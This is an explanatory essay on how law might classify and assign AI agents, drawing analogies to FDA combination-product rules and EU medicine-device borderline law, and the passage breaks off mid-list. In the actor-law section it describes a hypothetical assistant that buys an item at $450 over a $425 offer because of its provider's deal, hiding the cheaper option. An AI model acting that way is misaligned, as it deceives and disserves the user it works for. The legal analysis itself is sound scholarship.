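# Regulating AI agents that fit neither product nor service categories

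## What product, service and actor mean in law, and why AI agents mix them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, payment accounts or other programs. Companies sell agents by subscription, much as they sell other software. But agents often do work that governments reserve for licensed people or firms, such as managing savings or handling prescriptions, and they take actions that no person individually instructed. Legislators wrote most safety laws with only one of these features in mind. Some statutes govern things on sale, some govern the firms and professionals who do work for customers, and some rules apply to anyone who acts or has someone else act for them.

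Regulators had to deal with things that fit more than one legal category long before anyone sold an AI agent. A stent that releases a drug into an artery is both a device and a medicine, so they had to decide which rules it should meet and which officials should review it. They now face the same two decisions for agents.

### What an AI agent consists of

"AI agent" has no agreed legal definition. The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems" but doesn't define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, so researchers have written their own definitions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, included a system only if it met four conditions. It had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, turn a high-level goal into at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation (in practice, have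 write access to a computer), and handle under-specified instructions across a range of tasks.

The condition about changing things matters most for the law. A chatbot can write a bad travel itinerary, but a person still has to read it and act on it before any harm follows. That step disappears once the software can book the tickets. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that this human step limits the harm a text generator can do.

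An agent has layers, and different companies may control them. The model produces text and plans. The scaffolding is software that gives the model its instructions, stores its memory and passes its outputs to tools. The tools connect to outside systems, usually run by another organization such as a bank, pharmacy or booking site. The provider develops the agent and puts it on the market, the deployer (typically a business) uses it under its own authority, and the user gives it tasks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 members of the country's legal community to work out who is legally responsible for what, and IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists seven roles. It separates the suppliers of models, tools and building platforms from the firms that assemble the agent, and it includes third parties affected by the agent's actions.

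Sometimes one company controls most of the layers, as OpenAI does with the model and scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells software to businesses, instead runs its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and its customers configure the agents. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Nearly all the agents in their survey depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A fault in one model can therefore surface in many agents sold under other firms' names, and inspecting only the seller may reveal little about the fault.

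### Three styles of safety law

The labels "product law", "service law" and "actor law" are rough, because one field can combine all three. Health law, for example, includes approval of medicines, licensing of pharmacists and liability for a doctor's acts. Still, each type of law has a different starting point, which shapes many of its rules.

Under product law, the maker declares a product's intended purpose, which largely determines which safety tests apply. An authority, an accredited testing body or, for lower risks, the maker itself then checks the product against those tests before sale. If someone is harmed, the court examines the product and disregards how careful the maker was. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, Prifti explains that under EU law a claimant who shows a defect, a harm and a causal link between them can recover compensation even from a manufacturer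 who took proper care. Prifti connects this strictness with mass production. A factory can make the same article thousands of times, so it makes sense to hold the manufacturer responsible for the result.

A surgeon's results depend on individual skill, and Prifti observes that getting a second opinion is a normal part of a service but would be a flaw in manufacturing. Service law therefore begins with the person or firm providing the service. An authority grants a licence after checking competence and, in finance, capital. It then supervises the licence-holder's conduct without approving each consultation or trade. The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between activities that need a licence and those that do not. After harm, the usual standard is negligence, so the client must show that the professional failed to take reasonable care.

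A pending American case shows how a service complaint differs from a product complaint. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 after a person used ChatGPT to litigate without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* reports that the insurer's allegations include the unlicensed practice of law. That allegation objects to who did the work, so it would stand even if the software had performed flawlessly.

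Actor law starts with what someone does. Traffic rules bind whoever drives, and an employer answers for much of what employees do at work. The part most obviously relevant to AI agents is the law of agency, under which one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. The instruction implies authority to choose the courier, and the agent may reasonably pay $95 even if a less dependable service costs $75. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the principal the extra $50. The agent also owes the principal loyalty, so may not take a private benefit from the errand.

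This arrangement fails when the agent is software. Software cannot agree to act for anyone, it has no money to repay the $50, and the threat of a penalty does not restrain it as it would a person, so some person or company has to answer for it instead. The engineering definition of an agent requires neither legal personhood nor legal authority to act, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, so calling software an agent does not make it one in law.

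The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible if an agent they use to deal with customers does something illegal. The law firm Lewis Silkin, summarising the guidance in *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), adds that the responsibility is the same as for an employee, even if a third party designed or supplied the agent.

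An assistant that works for the consumer is a harder case. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) considers whether the company that sells such an assistant becomes the customer's legal agent, which would hold it to a high standard of care. The company may be able to avoid this by writing its terms of service so that it is an independent contractor, provided the way customers actually use the assistant fits that description. To show what the customer could lose, Riedl and Desai describe an assistant that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the assistant's provider has a deal with that seller. The customer may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

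The choice of style has these consequences:

| | Product law | Service law | Actor law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty | The maker, often with the importer or seller | The licensed firm or professional | Whoever acts, or the person for whom they act |
| When the check happens | Before sale, with some monitoring afterwards | Before the firm starts work, then through supervision | Mostly after the act |
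| Standard after harm | Strict: defect, harm and causal link | Negligence: failure to take reasonable care | Varies: breach of a rule, excess of authority, or responsibility for another's act |
| Which authority acts | A product-safety or medicines agency | A financial regulator or professional board | Courts, police, consumer-protection bodies |

Whether the law applies before or after harm probably matters most for safety. An essay in Lawfare contrasts regulation, in which a public authority sets and enforces standards before harm occurs, with liability, in which injured people sue afterwards. It recommends both for AI, as with drugs and medical devices. With liability alone, oversight depends on injured people working out what happened and proving it. The Singapore group expected consumers in particular to struggle with this because the systems are so technical and involve so many companies.

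### A subscription assistant

In an invented example, a company sells an AI personal assistant for a monthly fee. The customer connects it to a pharmacy account, a bank and a taxi app, and asks it to "keep things running". One morning the assistant calculates that the customer's blood-pressure tablets will run out on Thursday, and it requests a renewal of the repeat prescription. The balance in the current account is too low to cover the charge, so the assistant moves money from savings. It then books a taxi to the pharmacy for a free hour in the customer's calendar. The customer did not ask for any of these steps individually but would probably have approved of all of them.

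Products close to the invented assistant are already on sale, and they would need only a different set of connected accounts to match it. OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as able to browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, among other uses, having a Dot detect a price drop on a television the customer has already bought, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the customer approves. Meta's rival, Muse, can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments, according to *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026).

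Each kind of law covers part of what the assistant does. Product law covers the assistant as something sold, but the strictest checks depend on intended purpose, and a company that advertises help with everyday tasks has declared no medical or financial purpose. Service law certainly covers the pharmacy, the bank and the taxi operator, each under its own licence. It may also cover the assistant's provider if arranging a transfer between accounts requires permission, but a financial regulator examining the transfer would have no reason to look at the tablets. Actor law can be applied to any of the three steps, for example to decide whether the customer's instruction implied authority to use savings, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the savings account requires a day's notice for withdrawals. The payment fails, the pharmacy cancels the order and the customer misses two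 days of tablets. The bank and the pharmacy have both followed their own rules. The mistake is in the sequence of the assistant's steps, which no licence covers.

### Classification and assignment

Classification and assignment are easy to confuse. Classification means deciding which legal category a thing belongs to, and so which rules apply, while assignment means deciding which authority, or which part of one, takes charge of it. For an ordinary medicine, the first decision settles the second, because all medicines go to the medicines regulator. A product that is part drug and part device needs a separate assignment decision. US law classifies it as a combination product, then assigns it to a part of the drug regulator according to its primary mode of action, the single means of working expected to contribute most to its therapeutic effect.

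The EU's AI Act separates them in another way. Whether an agent counts as "high-risk" under the Act depends largely on its intended use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that national market surveillance authorities normally enforce the rules for high-risk systems, but the European Commission's AI Office does so when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it. Two assistants with identical features and the same classification could therefore fall under different authorities because one company trained its own model and the other bought one.

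*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain's policy of having existing regulators govern AI at the point of use, so that nobody has to decide what kind of thing an AI system is. The government acknowledged in 2021 that this could produce contradictory approaches across sectors and overlapping mandates. An assistant connected to a pharmacy, a bank and a taxi app, for example, has several points of use and could fall under several regulators.

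### Existing law or a new category

Many lawyers think existing law already covers agents, or will with adjustments. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) needs targeted refinement, not an overhaul. Courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether better treatment would have changed the outcome. Herbosch would also have them treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Most of the Singapore group likewise thought contract and negligence could resolve many cases. Desai (2026) argues from an engineering perspective that ordinary software design can address several of the feared harms, perhaps more firmly than the law disciplines a human agent.

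The opposing view is that agents need a category of their own. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues that "tool" and "person" are twentieth-century categories, and that product liability presumes manufacturers control what they make, which becomes less true as systems adapt after sale. The paper proposes replacing these categories with a three-tier classification of robots and agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) finds the same problem in tort law, which assumes either a simple tool under someone's control or an autonomous person who can be held responsible. An agent has some autonomy but can't be held responsible, because it is legally property.

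The confidence in existing law is best justified on the question of who pays compensation. Herbosch writes about tort, and IMDA's paper expressly leaves regulatory mechanisms aside, so neither shows that anyone would examine the hypothetical assistant before it reached a customer. Even on compensation, the Singapore group left open the case where every company in the chain takes the proper safeguards but the agent still does something unforeseeable, so no company is at fault.

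Even if the law gave the assistant a new category, officials would still have to decide whether the medicines regulator, the financial regulator or some new body should investigate the missed tablets. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing about the EU, attribute the difficulty to "regulatory fit", while others attribute it to scope. The AI Act does apply to agents, but its drafters assumed a bounded system with a stable risk and clearly separate roles. Poor regulatory fit describes the assistant's case better than either of the opening positions, because many rules apply to the assistant and the trouble arises when its actions fall into gaps between those rules.

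## How the US drug regulator assigns products that are part drug and part device

In the United States a single agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regulates drugs, devices and biological products such as vaccines and cell therapies. The maker of a drug-coated stent therefore knows which agency to approach, but may not know which part of FDA will take charge, and a lot of money can depend on that decision. Congress gave FDA a test for making it in 1990, and FDA later turned the test into a short algorithm with published worked examples.

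### Three centres and what they ask for

FDA divides product review among three centres. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (the drug centre) reviews drugs, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (the device centre) reviews most devices, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (the biologics centre) reviews most biological products.

The centres apply different law. To sell a new prescription drug, a company must normally show through clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective. The rules for devices vary with risk, as the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, explained in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). The lowest-risk devices (Class I) face only general controls, Class II devices must also meet specific performance rules, and only Class III devices need the kind of pre-sale approval that a new drug needs.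 Separate rules on registration, inspection and the reporting of injuries apply while the product is on the market.

Genus, the company in that case, made a liquid that patients swallow before an X-ray. It estimated that clearing the liquid as a device would cost about $60,000, while getting it approved as a drug would cost more than $500,000, plus more than $186,000 a year to keep it on sale. Those are a litigant's own estimates, but the court agreed that the drug route costs more on average.

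The legal definitions add to the difficulty because they overlap. A drug is any article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. A device is intended for the same uses, but it must also be an instrument, machine, implant or similar article, and it must not achieve its "primary intended purposes" through chemical action in or on the body or by being metabolised. Read literally, the drug definition therefore covers every device, including thermometers.

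### From the 1990 Act to the Cures Act

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required FDA to assign each combination product to one centre according to its primary mode of action, a phrase Congress did not define. FDA issued procedures in 1991, and the three centres signed agreements dividing up familiar product types. For example, a delivery device sold prefilled with a drug went to the drug centre. In 2002 Congress created the Office of Combination Products, which reports to FDA's head and is responsible for prompt assignment, timely review and consistent oversight after sale.

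By then, the undefined phrase "primary mode of action" was making assignments hard for companies to predict. Two slightly different products could go to different centres because of a subtle judgement about which of their effects was "primary". FDA responded by publishing a definition and a fallback procedure in *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (Federal Register, 2005). It had checked the definition against the vast majority of its past assignments and reported that none would have changed, so the rule mostly formalised what officials were already doing.

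The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 moved FDA's definition of primary mode of action into the statute almost unchanged, according to the FDA Law Blog. Its one substantive correction bars FDA from concluding that a product's primary mode of action is that of a drug or biologic solely because the product has some chemical action in or on the body. The law firm Finnegan describes this limit as consistent with FDA's earlier guidance. Other clauses favoured a single application for each product, created a type of meeting at which a company and FDA can agree on what approval will require, and reinforced the expectation that FDA's centres consult each other.

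### What counts as a combination product

The definition is in section 3.2(e) of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of FDA's *Product Jurisdiction* rules. It requires at least two different types of regulated article (drug, device or biological product) in one of these arrangements:

- The maker physically or chemically combines the parts into a single entity, such as a stent coated with a drug.
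- The maker packs separate products together, as in a first-aid kit that includes an antiseptic drug.
- The maker sells a product separately but intends it for use only with a particular approved product. Both must be necessary for the effect, and the approved product's label would have to change. A lamp that activates a light-sensitive drug could qualify.
- The maker labels an experimental product for use only with another specified experimental product, and both are necessary for the effect.

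Two drugs in one pill are not a combination product, because they are the same type of article. Nor is a drug sold with a dietary supplement. Whether a product qualifies also depends on its packaging and labelling. An empty syringe sold for general use is a device, but it becomes part of a combination product when a company packs it with a drug.

### The assignment algorithm

FDA first assigns each constituent part one mode of action, meaning the way it achieves its intended therapeutic effect, where "therapeutic" is broad enough to include diagnosis. Officials ask whether the part works as a biological product. If it does not, they ask whether it meets the device definition. If it does not meet that either, they treat it as a drug. This order is necessary because the drug definition is so broad. FDA explained in 2005 that without mutually exclusive categories, it would be hard to identify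 with certainty any mode of action other than that of a drug.

The assignment then follows section 3.4:

1. FDA determines the primary mode of action, the one "expected to make the greatest contribution to the overall intended therapeutic effects". The centre responsible for that type of article takes the lead.
2. If FDA cannot determine this with reasonable certainty, it chooses the centre that already regulates other combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness, looking at the product as a whole.
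3. If there are no such products, FDA chooses the centre with the most expertise in the most significant safety and effectiveness questions that the product raises.

"Reasonable certainty" means roughly that knowledgeable experts would have no doubt, given the information available at the time. One commenter on the draft rule worried that the standard was loose enough for officials to abuse, and FDA replied only that it would apply the standard appropriately. To decide which part contributes most, officials look at the intended use of the whole product, the intended effect of each part, how long each part contributes, and any data from the company or the scientific literature.

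The test for primary mode of action sends a product to the centre that best understands how it helps patients, which may not be the centre that best understands how it could harm them. FDA directly considers the most serious open questions about safety only under the expertise test. Even then, the relative risk of the parts is one factor among several. Others include whether the device has a novel design or the drug is a new molecule.

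#### The stent

A drug-eluting stent is a small scaffold that holds an artery open after surgeons widen it. Its coating slowly releases a drug that stops new tissue from growing and blocking the artery again. The scaffold has a device mode of action and the coating has a drug mode of action. FDA reasoned that the scaffold performs the product's main function, keeping the artery open, while the drug makes the stent safer or more effective than an uncoated one. The device centre therefore leads the review, and FDA does not need the fallback tests.

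#### The glaucoma lens

FDA's other example is a hypothetical contact lens that corrects vision and also releases a drug to treat glaucoma. Patients can take the drug in other ways, though the lens would make their daily routine simpler, and the lens can correct vision without the drug. Because neither effect supports the other, and officials have no common scale for comparing clearer sight with treated glaucoma, they cannot say with reasonable certainty which contributes more to the product's overall effect.

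FDA next looks for similar combination products. In the example, no company has yet submitted one that treats both conditions, so neither centre has dealt with the combination, although the device centre knows about vision-correcting lenses and the drug centre knows about glaucoma drugs. FDA therefore decides by expertise. The lens raises fairly routine questions, whereas the drug raises harder ones about its composition, manufacture and performance in patients. The drug centre has also reviewed other drugs delivered by contact lens, so it takes the lead.

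FDA then supposes that a second company applies with a lens that is identical in all material respects. Officials still cannot rank the two effects, but the drug centre now regulates a similar combination product, so the second lens goes there without a fresh comparison of expertise. Precedent makes the system predictable, but it also means that one early judgement about a new type of product can determine which centre regulates every later product of that type.

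The fallback tests can also favour the device centre. FDA imagined a spinal implant that releases a painkiller, for patients whose cancer has spread to the spine. Stabilising the bone and relieving long-term pain are independent effects, as with the lens, but the most significant questions concern the implant's strength and wear, so the device centre would lead.

#### Dependence on intended use

A product's lead centre can change with its intended use. In one FDA example, the device centre leads on a device that blocks a tumour's blood supply and is coated with a chemotherapy drug, because the example's data show that the device alone works much better than the drug alone. FDA added that the drug could provide the primary mode of action in such a product if the maker used a different drug or targeted a different condition. FDA also accepted that one product with two uses might have a different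 lead centre for each, and promised to minimise the inconvenience.

The maker declares a product's intended use, so it has some influence over how the product is assigned. The National Institutes of Health's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Combination Products*, written for inventors, advises companies to choose a regulatory pathway early in light of time, cost and patents. It also mentions, as a business consideration, changing the primary mode of action to get a less burdensome pathway. Companies may legitimately redesign a product to suit a pathway, but FDA has to judge whether the declared use matches what the product does.

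### Requests for designation

A company that is unsure of its product's classification or lead centre, or expects a dispute, can file a Request for Designation with the Office of Combination Products. The request describes the product, how the company makes it and how it works, and includes supporting data and a comparison with related products on the market. The company must also recommend a classification and a lead centre. Since 2005, it has had to base its choice of centre on FDA's definition and algorithm.

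The office has 60 days to answer. If it misses the deadline, the company's own recommendation becomes final. FDA can later change a designation, including one made by default, only with the company's written consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence. FDA therefore bears the consequences of delay, and a late reply could leave a product with a centre that FDA would not have chosen. This is tolerable mainly because all three centres belong to the same agency and can consult each other.

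Companies tend to file early in development, and FDA encourages them to, so that they can start working with the right reviewers. But at that stage neither the company nor FDA may know which part of the product will contribute most. A company with too little data for a formal request can ask for informal, non-binding feedback. If the right centre is already clear, the company can approach it directly. FDA noted in 2018 that some companies had wrongly believed they always needed a formal designation.

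### How the lead centre consults the others

The lead centre is responsible for the product before and after it goes on sale, but the other centres still take part. Under guidance from FDA (2020), the company deals with a contact person in the lead centre, even on matters that another centre understands better. For example, if the maker of a drug-eluting stent has a question about the drug, it asks the device centre through that centre's usual meeting procedure, and the device centre brings in reviewers from the drug centre. The company should then get a single combined answer. The Office of Combination Products oversees the timing of reviews, checks that the centres' advice is consistent, and sees that the consulting centres attend meetings where appropriate.

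The company usually submits one application, of the type the lead centre handles. FDA expects this application to allow an evaluation of each part substantially similar to the one it would get on its own, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on premarket review of combination products* (2022), a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A drug-led product that contains a device, for example, still needs engineering and performance data for the device.

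Reviewers also look at how the parts affect each other. The NIH guide gives the example of a stent that carries an FDA-approved drug. If patients previously took the drug in a form that spread through the whole body, the stent may produce a much higher concentration in the nearby tissue, so the company has to study the dose again.

FDA said in 2005 that the primary mode of action determines only which centre leads, and that officials decide separately which legal requirements apply and how many applications to ask for. This should make assignment matter less, but in practice the type of application usually follows the lead centre. How FDA classifies each part also matters, because calling a part a drug means the manufacturer is expected to provide the evidence that drug reviewers look for. Gibbs and Thomas (2018), in *FDA Announces Proposal to Amend Product Jurisdiction Regulation*, observe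 that manufacturers generally favour device status because the cost of getting to market can differ so much. The hardest disputes have therefore been about whether something is a drug or a device at all, which FDA must decide before it can apply the algorithm.

### Prevor and the meaning of "chemical action"

The French company Prevor makes Diphoterine Skin Wash, a spray for workers who have splashed acid or another corrosive chemical on their skin and have no shower nearby. The liquid is about 96% water and 4% diphoterine, a compound that neutralises acids and bases. Prevor had sold the spray as a device outside the United States since 1996. In August 2009 the company asked FDA to classify it as a device there, arguing that about 90% of the effect came from physically washing the chemical away and about 10% from neutralising it.

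FDA agreed that the canister was a device but classified the liquid as a drug, because the liquid achieved its primary purposes "at least in part" through chemical action. The spray was therefore a combination product, and FDA found that the liquid made the greater contribution. If the liquid had also been a device, the spray would have gone to the device centre with no need to find a primary mode of action, because two devices do not make a combination product.

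Prevor sued and won in *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2012). Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that FDA had stretched the statute by treating every purpose of the liquid as a primary purpose, and by treating any chemical contribution to a purpose as enough to rule out device status. Read literally, the "even in part" standard would deny device status to a product with even a trivial chemical effect. FDA insisted that trivial effects would not count, but the judge found no reasoned basis for that limit.

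Collyer also objected to how FDA had treated a similar product, Reactive Skin Decontamination Lotion. It comes with a sponge for removing toxic chemicals from the skin, and FDA regulated it as a device-led combination product. FDA argued that the sponge itself scrubs chemicals off, whereas Prevor's canister only delivers the liquid that does the washing. The judge called this "a most ephemeral distinction", since the force of the spray also helps remove the chemical. She sent the case back to FDA without deciding how the skin wash should be classified.

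FDA's *Diphoterine® Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (2015), a letter to Prevor's lawyers, summarises the agency's later decisions and a second ruling by Judge Collyer. In May 2013 FDA again classified the liquid as a drug. This time it identified a single primary purpose, to help prevent and minimise chemical burns, and asked whether chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to it. In September 2014 Collyer accepted that purpose and FDA's improved explanation of how the skin wash differed from similar products. She rejected the "meaningfully contributes" test because the statute excludes a product that *achieves* its purpose through chemical action, and chemical action can contribute to a purpose without achieving it.

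In January 2015 FDA applied the word "achieve" and reached the same classification a third time, with considerably better evidence than in 2009. Published standards require a portable emergency shower to deliver at least 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes. Prevor's largest canister held just over one gallon, so washing alone seemed unlikely to explain any benefit. In two studies of rats with acid burns, wounds rinsed with diphoterine healed better than wounds rinsed the same way with saline. FDA also used one of Prevor's laboratory experiments as evidence against the company. Prevor had calculated that making a small beaker of caustic solution harmless took 2.25 litres of diphoterine solution but would have taken about 1,000 litres of water.

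These results are strong evidence that the chemistry matters, though tests in a beaker are a poor guide to how well a spray physically removes a chemical from skin. FDA also had to judge how the skin wash would prevent burns if it worked, because FDA would not review whether the product worked until Prevor applied for permission to sell it. The law requires FDA to answer this kind of request within 60 days, but more than five years after the request was made, the dispute was still about which centre should carry out the review.

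The 2015 letter also shows how much the algorithm's result depends on how each part is classified. Under FDA's rules each part has only one mode of action. Once officials had classified the liquid as a drug, its whole effect counted as a drug effect, including any washing it did. Prevor had argued at one stage that even a combination product should go to the device centre if it worked mainly by physical means. FDA replied that the rules compare the contributions of the parts, and the canister was unlikely to contribute more than the liquid.

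### Complaints of bias and the 2018 proposal

Companies suspected that Prevor's experience was typical. David Fox, a former FDA lawyer who had advised its combination products programme, said that in almost every case FDA automatically sent a combination product with a chemical action to the drug centre (FDAnews, *Cures Act Leaves Combination Product Issues Unresolved*, 2017). The Cures Act's clause on chemical action addressed this complaint, but it might not have helped Prevor, because by 2015 FDA was no longer relying on the presence of a chemical effect alone.

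The overall numbers don't show whether FDA was biased. Finnegan reports that in 2015 the Office of Combination Products assigned 185 combination-product applications (about 53%) to the drug centre, 126 to the device centre and 39 to the biologics centre. But in many combination products, such as prefilled syringes, the drug plainly provides the main benefit, so no one would expect the device centre to lead. A fair test would need the outcomes for products whose status was in real doubt. It would also need review times, since a company may care less about which centre leads than about how long that centre takes.

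FDA proposed changes to its assignment rules in the Federal Register (2018). A company that disagreed with a designation could ask the Office of Combination Products to reconsider before appealing to more senior officials, or appeal directly. FDA wanted to abolish reconsideration because companies could not submit new information at that stage, so the office was unlikely to change its decision, and because some companies wrongly thought they had to request it before appealing. FDA estimated savings of $28,000 a year across the agency and industry, and a first-year cost of about $131,000 for companies to read and understand the new rules.

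Industry lawyers were unhappy with the proposal. Bradley Merrill Thompson, general counsel of the Combination Products Coalition, called the removal "particularly unusual" in RAPS's *FDA Proposes Changes to Classification Rules*. Gibbs, who had represented Prevor, and Thomas thought the proposal did not fix significant flaws in the decision process. According to RAPS's *AdvaMed Raises Questions With FDA’s Combo Product Proposed Rule* (2018), the device manufacturers' association AdvaMed argued that some of the revisions conflicted with the Cures Act. It also wanted FDA to make clear that a chemical action alone could not make a product's primary mode of action that of a drug.

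FDA appears never to have finalised the proposal. It would have moved requests for designation to a different section, but FDA's *Acts, Rules and Regulations* page still lists them under section 3.7. The NIH guide also still lists asking the Office of Combination Products to reconsider as an option for companies. The assignment test has the same wording as in 2005, according to *Designated agency component* in eCFR, the online copy of the regulations.

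### Genus and the limits of FDA's discretion

Prevor and FDA disputed whether the company's liquid met the device definition. In Genus, FDA conceded that the company's product appeared to meet the definition but still wanted to regulate it as a drug.

The product, Vanilla SilQ, contains barium sulfate, an inert salt. It coats the digestive tract and absorbs X-rays, so the coated areas stand out on the image. Doctors use many such "contrast agents". Some work chemically or through metabolism and so could not be devices, but all of them met the drug definition. FDA had for years regulated the whole group as drugs so that similar products would face the same rules. After an inspection in 2016 and a warning letter in 2017, Genus filed a Request for Designation asking for device status. The Office of Combination Products refused, and Genus sued.

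FDA argued that if a product meets both the drug and device definitions, and the statute doesn't specify which one prevails, Congress must have left the choice to FDA. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in April 2021. Every device also meets the drug definition, so FDA's reading would have let it move any device into the drug regime. The judges applied the ordinary principle that a specific provision takes precedence over a general one, and the device definition is the more specific of the two. The court added, in a passage quoted in Justia's *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), that Congress would hardly have built elaborate, risk-based regimes and then let FDA override them by relabelling a low-risk device.

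The court left open whether Vanilla SilQ was a device, because both sides had accepted that it appeared to qualify. The judges did remark in a footnote that it was "not immediately obvious" how a contrast agent could be an instrument, machine or similar article. FDA can presumably still find, on proper evidence, that a particular product fails the device definition, but if it finds that a product meets the definition, it cannot choose to apply the drug rules instead.

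Courts had faulted FDA for treating near-identical products differently, including in Prevor's first case. FDA had avoided that problem by regulating every contrast agent as a drug, but the D.C. Circuit had now ruled that it could not do so. Two contrast agents with the same medical use might therefore have to follow different rules because one worked chemically and the other did not.

FDA (2021) announced that the government would not appeal. The agency planned to regulate products that met both definitions as devices, unless the statute indicated that Congress intended otherwise, and it began listing the approved drugs that would have to switch. Congress intervened before the list was complete. According to FDA's account of the aftermath, a 2022 law deemed contrast agents, radioactive drugs and certain over-the-counter drugs to be drugs, regardless of the general definitions. FDA got the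 uniform treatment it had wanted for contrast agents only because Congress named the category. The law did not name some eye products, and Pink Sheet's *Contrast Agents Regain ‘Drug’ Status* reports that FDA still has to decide case by case whether each one is a drug or a device.

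## How European law classifies products on the border between medicine and device

A company that sells a drug-coated stent in the United States deals with one agency, whichever of its centres leads the review. In the European Union, classification also determines what kind of organisation examines the product. Medicines are assessed by public authorities, including the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates many new drugs for the whole EU. Devices above the lowest risk class generally go to a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a member state. The manufacturer can choose any notified body with the right designation. Once it has the body's certificate, it can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

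If a medicine and a device form a single product, EU law regulates it under either medicines law or device law, with no third regime for products that are part of each. Where it is unclear which law applies, national authorities decide, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers for applicants, marketing authorisation holders of medicinal products* (2025). A company selling in all 27 member states could therefore have the same product classified differently in different states.

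### Medicines by presentation and by function

Directive 2001/83, the EU's main medicines law, defines a medicine in two ways, and a product needs to meet only one definition. It is a medicine "by presentation" if the seller presents it as treating or preventing disease. It is a medicine "by function" if people can use it to diagnose a condition, or to restore, correct or modify bodily functions through a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action.

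A sugar pill sold as a cure for arthritis would be a medicine by presentation even though it does nothing. The European Court of Justice's *Hecht-Pharma v Bezirksregierung Lüneburg* (2009) explains that courts read this definition broadly to protect buyers from products that lack the effect they are entitled to expect. But looking like a medicine is not enough. The same court's *Commission v Germany* (2007) held that capsule form alone did not make a garlic-powder product a medicine, since companies sell many foods in capsules.

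Whether a product is a medicine by function depends on evidence about that particular product. Authorities must consider its composition and its effects on the body, as far as science can establish them. They must also consider how people use it, how widely it sells, how familiar consumers are with it and what risks it carries. A product is not a medicine by function if it contains too little of an ingredient to have an appreciable effect when used as intended, even though the ingredient may be a powerful drug in larger amounts.

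Being dangerous does not make a product a medicine either. In *BIOS v Saarland* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that a product containing an ingredient that affects the body at certain doses is not a medicine by function if, in normal use, it endangers health but cannot restore, correct or modify bodily functions. Five years later, in *Penal procedure against D, G*, the Court also excluded certain herb and cannabinoid products from the definition. Regulators worried about a harmful product may therefore have to use another law against it.

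### Ancillary substances and single-use delivery devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Devices Regulation, governs medical devices. Authorities deciding whether a product falls under this regulation or under medicines law must take "particular account" of its principal mode of action, a concept similar to the American primary mode of action. Article 1 gives more specific rules for products that combine a device and a medicine.

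Article 1(8) covers devices with a medicinal substance built in. Device law governs the whole product if the substance's action is ancillary, meaning it supports what the device does, and medicines law governs if the substance's action is the principal one. Article 1(9) covers devices that deliver a medicine, such as syringes and inhalers. Medicines law governs the whole product only if the device and the medicine form a single unit, the maker intends them solely for use together, and the unit is not reusable. Otherwise, device law governs the device and medicines law governs the medicine.

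| Arrangement | Example | Law that governs | Check on the other part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in substance supports the device | Drug-eluting stent, bone cement containing an antibiotic | Device law | A medicines authority gives an opinion on the substance |
| Built-in substance does the main work | Medicine containing an ingestible sensor | Medicines law | The device part must meet the relevant device safety requirements |
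| Delivery device and medicine form one single-use unit | Prefilled syringe | Medicines law | The device part must meet the relevant device safety requirements |
| Delivery device is separate or reusable | Vial packed with an empty syringe | Each part follows its own law | Each part goes through its own procedure |

FDA would treat the vial and syringe as one combination product. In the EU they remain two products in one box.

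Article 1(9) is also much easier to apply than a comparison of therapeutic contributions. An official can usually tell by looking at an injector pen whether a patient can refill it. But the resulting classification has little to do with risk. A disposable pen and a refillable one may deliver the same dose of insulin in the same way, yet medicines law governs the disposable pen as a whole, while the refillable pen is a device. A manufacturer can presumably choose which regime applies by making the pen disposable or refillable.

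### How one authority reviews the other's part

A notified body that knows about metal fatigue may know little about the drug on a stent. Annex IX of the European Union regulation therefore requires it to consult a medicines authority before it certifies a device with an ancillary medicinal substance. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The notified body checks that the substance is useful as part of the device, given the device's intended purpose.
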